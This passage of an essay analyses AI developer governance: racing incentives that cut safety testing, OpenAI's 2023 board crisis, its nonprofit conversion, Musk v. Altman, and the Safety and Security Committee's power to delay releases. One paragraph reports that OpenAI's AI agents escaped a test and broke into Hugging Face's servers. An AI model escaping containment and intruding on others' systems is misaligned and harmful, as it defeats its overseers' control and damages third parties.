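| Full tests | Skips tests | 20% | 25% |
| Skips tests | Skips tests | 50% | 20% |

In the second row, for example, A's own system contributes 8 percentage points (80% of 10%) and B's contributes 6 (20% of 30%). Whatever B does, A sees less risk if it skips tests. If B thinks the same about A, both will skip tests, although each would see less risk if both tested fully. If B's true risks are the same as A's, the race raises the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 10%.

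A nonprofit board offers no protection here, because the nondistribution constraint only limits profit-taking and the directors are pursuing their mission. A hurries because it distrusts B. If A thought B's system was exactly as safe as its own, it would test fully whatever B did. If B tests fully and the other numbers are unchanged, skipping tests looks safer to A only if A puts B's risk above about 18%. In a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Felstead cites, hostility between teams can similarly increase the danger.

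This is a particular problem for mission-driven developers, because people who start a company out of distrust for the existing ones are likely to rate the risk their rivals pose as high. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety.

### What a leader can do with a comfortable lead

The usual reply is that a developer far enough ahead can slow down with little risk of losing its lead. Suppose A would finish first 95% of the time with full tests and 99% of the time without them. It then sees a risk of 6.25% if it tests fully and 10.2% if it doesn't, so it should test fully. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when two teams know each other's abilities, the leader takes more care the larger its lead.

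A nonprofit with a lead over its rivals could behave differently from an ordinary company, because an investor-owned leader that paused for three months to work on safety would still lose three months of sales. A developer might reasonably argue that it must race now to gain a lead it can use for safety work later. But rivals also speed up, and the leader has to recognise when to stop and still have enough money and independence from its suppliers to do so. Anthropic does not claim to have such a lead. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

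OpenAI could also avoid this need by keeping its Charter's promise to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors received nothing.

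If developers kept such a promise, it could end a race for money or fame. It would do less about a race caused by distrust, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned. In the example, A would refuse to help B for the same reason it was racing against B. The promise might still matter if A had only mild doubts about B, or if A's directors believed B was safe but wanted to win anyway.

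OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and help it has also become much more expensive to keep. In 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees and few investors. If it stopped competing now, it would lose customers but still have to pay its suppliers. It could let the other project use its computing power, but someone would have to pay for that. Competition law may also be an obstacle. Felstead lists agreements to restrict output or divide a market among those that could get developers into trouble with regulators, even when the purpose is safety.

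### Developers that took other routes

DeepMind, a London company, got the money it needed by selling itself to Google in 2014. Google then paid for its research through years of heavy losses. DeepMind's founders spent several years seeking more independence and proposed a legal structure like those that nonprofits use, because they thought that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May.

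DeepMind didn't have to promise outside investors a return or meet a supplier's revenue targets, but its founders had no other source of money on the scale Google provided, and Google had little reason to give up control. The founders would have been in a stronger position to negotiate in 2014, before the sale. It is unclear how much difference independence would have made, since DeepMind would presumably still have needed Google's money and computers.

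Other AI developers remained nonprofits and worked with much less money and computing power. In 2022, EleutherAI, a volunteer group that later became a nonprofit, released a language model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using computing power donated by a cloud company. OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier, had 175 billion. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia to build open models over five years. By comparison, Anthropic's commitments for the year starting in October 2026 average about $194 million a day.

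Neither organisation necessarily wanted to reach the frontier. Both publish their models so that other researchers can study them, which is useful even when the models are not the most advanced. Their record fits the view that donations can't pay for frontier training, but it gives little evidence of how a nonprofit would treat a dangerous model, because neither has had one to withhold.

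## The leverage of staff

Employees can influence a board they do not elect. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and a developer that lost most of them at once would have little left to sell. Staff who joined for the mission could threaten to leave to hold executives to it, but those who own shares could also use that threat against a board that wants to slow down.

### Do people accept lower pay for a mission?

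Economists speak of a labour donation when someone works for less than she could earn elsewhere because she believes in the work. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled in 2005 what an employer can save this way. An employee chooses how much effort, e, to put into a project, and e is also the chance that it succeeds. Effort costs her e²/2. If the project succeeds, she gets a bonus, b, and satisfaction worth θ to her, which is zero if she cares only about money. She does best by setting e = b + θ. Satisfaction therefore motivates her just as money would, and the employer can offer a smaller bonus.

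The size of the saving depends on her other offers. Suppose the employer pays nothing but the bonus. She then ends up with (b + θ)²/2 on average, so if a rival offers her a job worth u, she will stay only if the bonus is at least:

b = √(2u) − θ

If u is 0.18, someone indifferent to the mission needs a bonus of 0.6, while someone with θ = 0.2 will accept 0.4 and work equally hard. When rivals raise their offers, the bonus has to rise too, but θ stays the same, so the mission saves the employer a smaller share of its pay bill.

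Outside AI, nonprofits seem to save only modestly on pay. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (Johnston and Johnston, 2020) uses Florida tax records to follow people who changed jobs between 2003 and 2012. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5% less on average, mostly because they tended to earn less wherever they worked. People who moved from a for-profit to a nonprofit lost only about 1% compared with people who moved between for-profits. The loss was about 10% for people near the top of the pay scale and 13% in legal aid. Hospital staff lost nothing, and childcare workers gained 5%.

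High earners may not be donating all of the pay they lose. The tax authority can fine a nonprofit's directors for approving unreasonable pay, which gives them a reason to keep top salaries down. The records also don't show how hard people worked, so some may have taken less money for an easier job.

*Nonprofit Wages* (Hirsch, Macpherson and Preston, 2017) also concludes that similar workers in similar jobs earn about the same in both sectors. It cites a study by Jones that found nonprofits paid less only where they offered a small share of the jobs. A nonprofit with few posts can fill them with applicants keen enough to accept less, but one that needs many people has to hire some who want the market rate. OpenAI was the first kind of nonprofit in 2015 and became more like the second as it grew.

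A mission can attract people to a for-profit employer too. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, randomly chose which applicants for short online jobs would learn about the employer's social responsibility. In one experiment, applicants who learned of it asked for 44% less pay, according to Columbia Business School, which stresses that the effect also appears at for-profit employers. These were small, temporary jobs, so the figure is weak evidence about careers. Many people don't know their employer's legal form. In Florida's official records, 72% of hospital workers had a nonprofit employer, but Johnston and Johnston found that only 43% said so in a survey.

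### What changes when staff own shares

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, made an unusually large labour donation. He testified in 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join the company. He also estimated that his stake in OpenAI was by then worth about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Joshua Achiam, another witness from the company, put his own stake at more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026).

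When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, it became able to offer staff a stake in the business, which meant that safety decisions could cost them money. If a delay lowers the company's value by 5%, someone with $10 million in shares loses $500,000, at least on paper.

Wealth can also make an employee more independent. Someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to resign over a decision she thinks is dangerous. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, and until an employee sells hers, her fortune depends on the company's success and on the goodwill of the people who run it.

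### November 2023 at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, who was also a director, told him on a video call. Altman asked how he could help, according to an account of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

The board had clear legal power to do this, and neither investors nor employees had a vote. Besides Sutskever, the directors behind the decision were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) noted that the independent directors held no equity. The only reason it gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. The board named Mira Murati, the chief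 technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. Brockman then quit.

By Monday, Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). OpenAI's employees wrote to the board that they might follow, and that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They demanded that all the directors resign, that two new independent directors take over, and that Altman and Brockman return, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The signers also accused the board of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

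More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed the letter when it first became public, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. By the end of Monday, 747 had signed, or 97% of the staff, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and investors had taken the employees' side. Murati signed first, although she had complained to the board about Altman's management, and Sutskever also signed.

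The employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). In April the company's value had been only about $28 billion, according to the trade site HRKatha. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*). If employees had sold $1 billion of stock, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average.

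Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and the share sale was soon on track again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. In March 2024 Altman regained his seat and three more directors joined, most of whom had experience running large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, later testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

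### Was the dismissal about safety?

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, and without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

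In 2026, the former directors described the same loss of trust but connected it to safety. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner testified to a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors doubted they could believe what Altman told them, when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

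Two people who had signed the employees' letter gave evidence that supports the directors. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Altman denied being dishonest.

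These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The nonprofit board doesn't seem to have dismissed Altman over any particular model, so it wasn't stopping a dangerous release. But directors who depend on a chief executive for information can't supervise safety if they don't believe him. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board could not accept a chief executive misleading people about a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, although it is disputed whether Altman did so. WilmerHale's conclusion is weaker evidence than a court's would be, because the directors who hired the firm had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

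### Why the board gave in

One reading is that the directors were in a strong position but handled the dismissal badly. They told the staff almost nothing, so employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and an unexplained accusation. They had not secured the support of Murati, their choice as successor, or warned Microsoft. They also acted weeks before the share sale was due to close. If the staff had read in 2023 what Sutskever and Murati later said under oath, some would probably have refused to sign. The directors may have feared that Altman would organise resistance if they warned him, and McCauley testified to hearing that he and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup". That fear would be a reason to keep the plan secret before the dismissal, but it doesn't justify the days of silence that followed.

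The other reading is that legal control of a company gives a board little power if staff and investors can leave together. An employee with $2 million in shares might privately think the board is right. If she signs and the letter works, Altman returns and she can sell her shares. If it fails, she has a job at Microsoft. If she refuses to sign, she hardly changes the outcome, but she might be left with worthless shares in a company her colleagues have quit. She has good reason to sign, whatever she thinks of Altman, so the 747 signatures are poor evidence of what employees believed about him. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

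Microsoft's offer also weakened the directors' case for holding out. The employees would have carried on together at an ordinary corporation that already had access to OpenAI's technology, without a nonprofit supervising them. If they had scattered instead, the end of OpenAI might have slowed down a technology the directors considered dangerous. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have decided that giving in would do less harm than holding out. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's return but confirmed that he had made plans to hire OpenAI's staff.

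Bad handling probably explains why almost nobody took the board's side, but the employees' threat would have been powerful against a careful board too, since it would have faced the same share sale and the same offer from Microsoft. OpenAI's growth also mattered. It had about 100 employees in 2019, so at least 670 of the 770 had joined after it could offer them a stake in the business. Besley and Ghatak warn that staff who match an organisation's mission will resist attempts to change it. Most of OpenAI's staff had joined Altman's fast-growing company, and they may have thought the board was changing the mission.

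Employees can revolt against an ordinary board too, but its directors seldom want to do something that would wipe out the value of the shares. A nonprofit board is supposed to be willing to do that, and its employees have the most reason to stop it when it tries.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. This doesn't show that a board can't delay a model, because most safety decisions are much smaller than dismissing a chief executive. A three-month delay would cost each employee some money but give few of them a reason to leave. If an executive ignored the board's order to delay, however, the board's last resort would be to dismiss him, and OpenAI's executives know that staff pressure helped reverse Altman's dismissal.

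### Staff who wanted more caution

Employees have also pushed for more caution, usually in smaller numbers and by leaving. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. According to 中国企业家杂志, some people in the group around Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been uneasy since OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, which they thought gave Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. Their departure gave cautious researchers their own company, but it also removed them from OpenAI and created a close rival.

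Shares can make former employees reluctant to criticise a company. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. Even an unused threat could have kept people quiet, because few would risk most of their savings to publish a criticism.

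A group of former employees has since signed an open letter against OpenAI's plan to become a conventional for-profit, as Goldman reported. Campbell left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI dissolved her team. Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers publicly resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Anthropic's trust therefore does not prevent such disputes.

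OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. A week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three published a letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. They denied mishandling information and wrote that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

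*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust", denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no details.

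Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that was stricter than security required. But outside evaluators get much of their information from employees, and they will learn less if employees now check with a lawyer before each conversation. Three researchers also have little bargaining power, whereas the employees of 2023 could threaten to quit en masse and had a large employer ready to hire them all.

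### Does a mission or a legal form keep people?

Staff of frontier developers can usually get very good offers elsewhere. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. High earners in Florida gave up, on average, at most 10% of their pay for a mission. A willingness to give up that much would not keep someone from leaving for an employer that offered several times as much. People who turn such offers down must either care far more about the mission or expect their current shares to earn them even more.

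The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round.

The developers' order on retention doesn't follow their legal form. OpenAI was the only one of the four under a nonprofit's control, yet it kept fewer people than DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI could reflect its reputation for safety, but Anthropic was also a younger company whose shares were rising quickly, and pay alone can produce a small difference in retention. A mission probably helps a developer recruit some people, as it helped OpenAI recruit Sutskever. Measuring how much it helps would require knowing how many of those who moved took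 a pay cut.

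## Turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company

American law requires a charity's assets to keep serving its purpose. In a conversion, which is a change from nonprofit to for-profit ownership or control, the charity must get fair value for what it gives up and spend that value on its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit therefore could not simply give its business to the investors and many staff who would have gained from dividing it.

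### Who can object when a charity sells its business

Suppose a for-profit chain buys a nonprofit hospital worth $100 million. If the chain pays full value, the charity survives as a foundation that can spend the money on something close to its old purpose, such as clinics for the poor. If the chain pays only $70 million, its shareholders gain $30 million at the public's expense, even though the charity never paid anyone a dividend. Some college owners could profit by having a nonprofit overpay for what it bought. In a sale like the hospital's, the danger is that the nonprofit sells for too little, perhaps because its managers expect shares in the new company.

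The hospital's patients can't sue to stop such a sale, and in most cases neither can its donors. That is the state attorney general's job. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites a state law that gives his office the main responsibility for supervising charities and protecting their assets. The law also covers out-of-state charities that operate in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is chartered in Delaware and has its offices in California, so either state could have gone to court over the restructuring.

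An attorney general can demand documents that a donor would never see, but he also has interests beyond the nonprofit's mission. The first condition in California's memorandum is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state, and the opening paragraphs emphasize the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. Most of the nonprofit's beneficiaries do not vote in California. There is no sign that Attorney General Rob Bonta gave up anything on safety in return for jobs, but someone acting only for humanity at large would have had no reason to require that the headquarters stay in California.

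State supervision can also fail. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) describes the collapse of Allegheny, a nonprofit hospital system in Pennsylvania. Researchers blamed the state government as well as Allegheny's board, auditors and others. Pennsylvania law was unclear about what the attorney general could do about a nonprofit's transactions.

### What happened to hospitals that converted

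Sloan used patient records from 1988 to 1996 to compare hospitals before and after they changed owners. When government or nonprofit hospitals became for-profit, deaths in hospital did not change, but more patients developed pneumonia as a complication. Other research he reviewed found more deaths after discharge, which counts of hospital deaths miss. The new owners did not admit fewer uninsured or Medicaid patients.

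A later study, *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014), compared 237 converting hospitals with matched hospitals that did not convert. It found that the converting hospitals' finances improved and their mortality did not change. This makes a large rise in deaths unlikely, but 237 hospitals are too few to rule out a rise as small as the 2% gap that Devereaux and colleagues estimated.

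Written commitments in sale contracts seem to have helped in some cases. Sloan describes three teaching hospitals bought by investor-owned chains. All three kept up their medical training, partly because the contracts required the buyers to fund teaching and charity care. The researchers who studied them warned that all three were doing well financially at the time, and that their missions could change if money became tight.

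Sloan and a colleague found that investors who turned hospitals into for-profits earned well above the normal return for such investments, which suggests that the sellers often charged too little. For example, if investors need a return of 10% a year, a hospital that earns $10 million a year is worth $100 million to them. If they buy it for $70 million, they earn about 14%. The researchers could adjust only crudely for promises that buyers had made, such as continuing to treat the poor, and an earlier study of North and South Carolina found returns closer to normal.

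### Why failing hospitals are an imperfect guide

Most of these hospitals were in trouble, in an industry Sloan calls "more like steel than e-commerce". In case studies of 16 hospitals that changed owners between 1993 and 1996, all but one gave present or expected financial stress as a reason, and some would otherwise have closed.

A nearly bankrupt hospital may become safer when a new owner pays for equipment, even if that owner cuts corners elsewhere. The two effects could cancel out and leave mortality unchanged. OpenAI was growing quickly, so it had no financial crisis for a conversion to fix. Without the conversion, it would probably have remained under full nonprofit control and raised less money, or raised it on worse terms. The hospital studies therefore can't show that conversion does no harm to a thriving organisation.

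Hospital conversions do resemble OpenAI's restructuring in one respect, which is who starts them. Sloan cites a review which found that the nonprofit's own trustees start most hospital conversions, and OpenAI's board also proposed its own restructuring. When the people responsible for protecting the charity want the deal, any opposition has to come from outside the organization.

### The plan OpenAI dropped

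In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure close to the usual pattern for hospital conversions. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit would have owned some shares and hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over AI models than any other minority shareholder.

Not For Private Gain, whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee, urged the attorneys general to block the plan. A charity that sells a hospital can use the money to pay for care elsewhere. But OpenAI's nonprofit existed to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and it could hardly buy comparable power over another frontier developer, so even a very good price might not have made up for the loss of control.

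The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, were already involved. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024 and later hired the investment bank Moelis to assess the deal. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and both states. The Delaware Department of Justice more directly credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

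The contrast between xAI and OpenAI is good evidence that starting as a nonprofit mattered. When xAI dropped its public benefit status, it had no charitable assets for a state to protect. OpenAI did have such assets, and it had to negotiate for a year and give up the main part of its plan.

The two states also used the review to press for safer products. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they warned OpenAI's board that it had to improve safety. According to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025), Bonta described safe deployment as "mandated by OpenAI’s charitable mission", an argument he could not have used against Google or Meta.

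The table condenses Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first proposal and the final deal.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Managed it directly | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors; can veto decisions on safety and security |
| When profit and mission conflict | Mission first | Directors balance them | Mission first on safety and security; otherwise directors balance them |
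| Attorneys general | Could oversee the business through the nonprofit | Almost no oversight of the business | Oversee the nonprofit's use of its powers, and 20 agreed requirements |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, by press reports, and all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% of the equity, by press reports | 26% of the equity and a warrant for more |

### The conditions that bear on safety

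OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation legally requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Suppose a three-month delay would cost $2 billion in sales and remove a small risk of a serious cyberattack. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $2 billion against the risk, but OpenAI's directors may not count the lost sales as a loss to shareholders. They could still argue that the mission needs the money, because a poorer OpenAI would have less influence over how AGI turns out.

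The clause's effect also depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. It expressly covers everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does, so directors can't treat a matter as purely commercial once the committee has taken it up. They can more easily classify a product change as ordinary business if it never reaches the committee.

The SSC's veto comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the company, which gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds. Its chair must receive whatever information the company's directors receive. But the fullest description of the committee's powers is apparently in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

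The nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors comes from Class N shares, which only the nonprofit holds. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself, or create other shares with a vote on directors. These protections are strong against outsiders but weaker against the nonprofit's own board, nearly all of whose members also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit's board may give up the Class N shares. California would presumably get its 21 days' notice of that change, and would then have to persuade a court to stop it.

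Both states asked for at least one more director, besides the SSC's chair, who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had a year to arrange this, and Paul Christiano was appointed in September 2026, just before the deadline. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

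Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major changes. If the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle take the nonprofit's directors to court. But the attorneys general depend largely on what OpenAI tells them, so they would probably find out too late to stop the release. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require written records of the committee's reasoning, made at the time of each important decision. Those records would make a later case much easier to prove, and directors who know this might be more careful.

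### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's original promises. He filed in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and filed again in federal court that August. At trial, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning the $38 million he had donated into a for-profit venture, and of enriching themselves unjustly. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He had dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

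His right to sue was in doubt from the start. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) noted that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had ruled that he could not seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf. She had also refused his request to block an early version of the restructuring. He could still sue, but only as a donor over his own gifts, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had given them without conditions (The Decoder, 2026).

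The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure, and an expert for his side attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim, so it failed if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that his regular donations ended in 2017 and that the for-profit company was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, by his account, OpenAI removed its profit caps.

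The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that he would find an appeal difficult (Fortune, 2026). The timing dispute was a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

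So nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust, but the case shows how hard it is for a donor to challenge a gradual conversion. OpenAI changed in steps. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but by the time the harm is obvious, the deadline for suing over the step that caused it may have passed. Few donors could afford such a case, and this one owned a competitor, which made it easy for OpenAI's lawyers to question his motives.

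### What the public gained and lost

The public's clearest gain is money. The Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health, including open medical datasets and funding for scientists, and to what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning technical work that protects society from AI's risks. This followed a $50 million fund for community groups and other nonprofits. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had done little philanthropy.

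Most of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, and the announcement gave no timetable for spending the $25 billion. The Foundation's share of the company also fell to about 22.5% in 2026, presumably because the company had issued new shares. The resilience grants also create a conflict of interest, because the most useful safety research might expose faults in OpenAI's own models, which would hurt the company and reduce the Foundation's wealth.

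Against this, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps. Whether that was a bad bargain depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let T be the most that everyone with a capped stake could ever collect, and V the total profit that OpenAI eventually pays out. Leaving aside its small stake in the equity, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules until V passed T, and V − T after that. With 26% of the shares it gets 0.26V. The old rules are better for it when:

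V − T > 0.26V, or V > 1.35T

If T were $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out that amount, the nonprofit would get $260 billion under the new rules and almost nothing under the old ones. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would get $780 billion instead of $2 trillion. The public gave up the most in the scenario the caps were meant for, in which AGI makes one company extraordinarily rich.

This leaves out the warrant, which would help the nonprofit in the same scenario. It also assumes V would be the same either way, but OpenAI argued that investors would not invest enough without ordinary shares. Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI has published neither the full caps nor the size of the warrant. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

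The nonprofit's loss of control is harder to value. It used to manage the whole business, and now has final authority only over safety and security. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that even the remaining control "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. The board did try to in November 2023, but its failure rather supports his view. If the old powers were unusable in practice, the public lost little when OpenAI narrowed them, and regular meetings with two attorneys general may be worth more. Not For Private Gain, which regrets the restructuring, accepts that the states might now supervise OpenAI more actively.

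Of the nonprofit's old powers, the control over AGI that OpenAI had reserved for it would have mattered most in an emergency. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also used to exclude AGI. Under the new deal, according to Transformer, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that reach human-level intelligence. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release by OpenAI or the affiliates it controls, which do not include Microsoft, and the published conditions give the committee no power over a model that Microsoft already has.

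## What OpenAI's nonprofit has done with its power over safety

Since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation has been able to stop the company it controls from releasing a model, but it publishes almost nothing about how it uses this power. The evidence comes mainly from sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's own statements, and campaigners who think the Foundation does too little.

### How a release decision reaches the nonprofit

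The company's employees first test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, then judges whether the model has reached a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are strong enough. Altman or a delegate considers the group's recommendation and decides whether the model is safe to release. As Stokel-Walker describes it, the process ends with the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require stronger safeguards or halt the release.

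The committee's remit also covers model development. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) quote the agreements with the attorneys general, under which the SSC oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". The SSC could therefore object to how OpenAI trains or tests a model well before a release is planned. But OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, or explained which decisions count as safety decisions.

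The SSC can object only to what it knows about, and the people who know the most are company employees. Suppose testers give a model ten hours to break into a practice network and it fails, though it would have succeeded in fifty. The testers can truthfully report that it failed. A committee member would discover the problem only by asking how long the test lasted and whether a real attacker would stop so soon, which takes time and technical knowledge.

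The committee has a few other sources of information. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, observes the company's board meetings, though the directors there also get most of their information from management. Staff can write to the SSC, as the three dismissed safety researchers did in October 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot that brings in staff from four outside organisations, including METR, to examine the company's safety work. Altman had promised outsiders the same access as an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that. The assessors would help the SSC most if they reported to it directly, because management could not then choose what the committee heard.

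### The delays Kolter described

On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more data before its final review had also delayed models many other times. He said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, calls this encouraging.

His testimony is the best evidence so far that the nonprofit affects when OpenAI releases models. He gave it under oath, and delaying a model usually loses sales. But the testimony also helped OpenAI's defence, because Musk was arguing that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Outsiders don't know which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before the October 2025 restructuring, so some of the delays may predate the powers it gained then.

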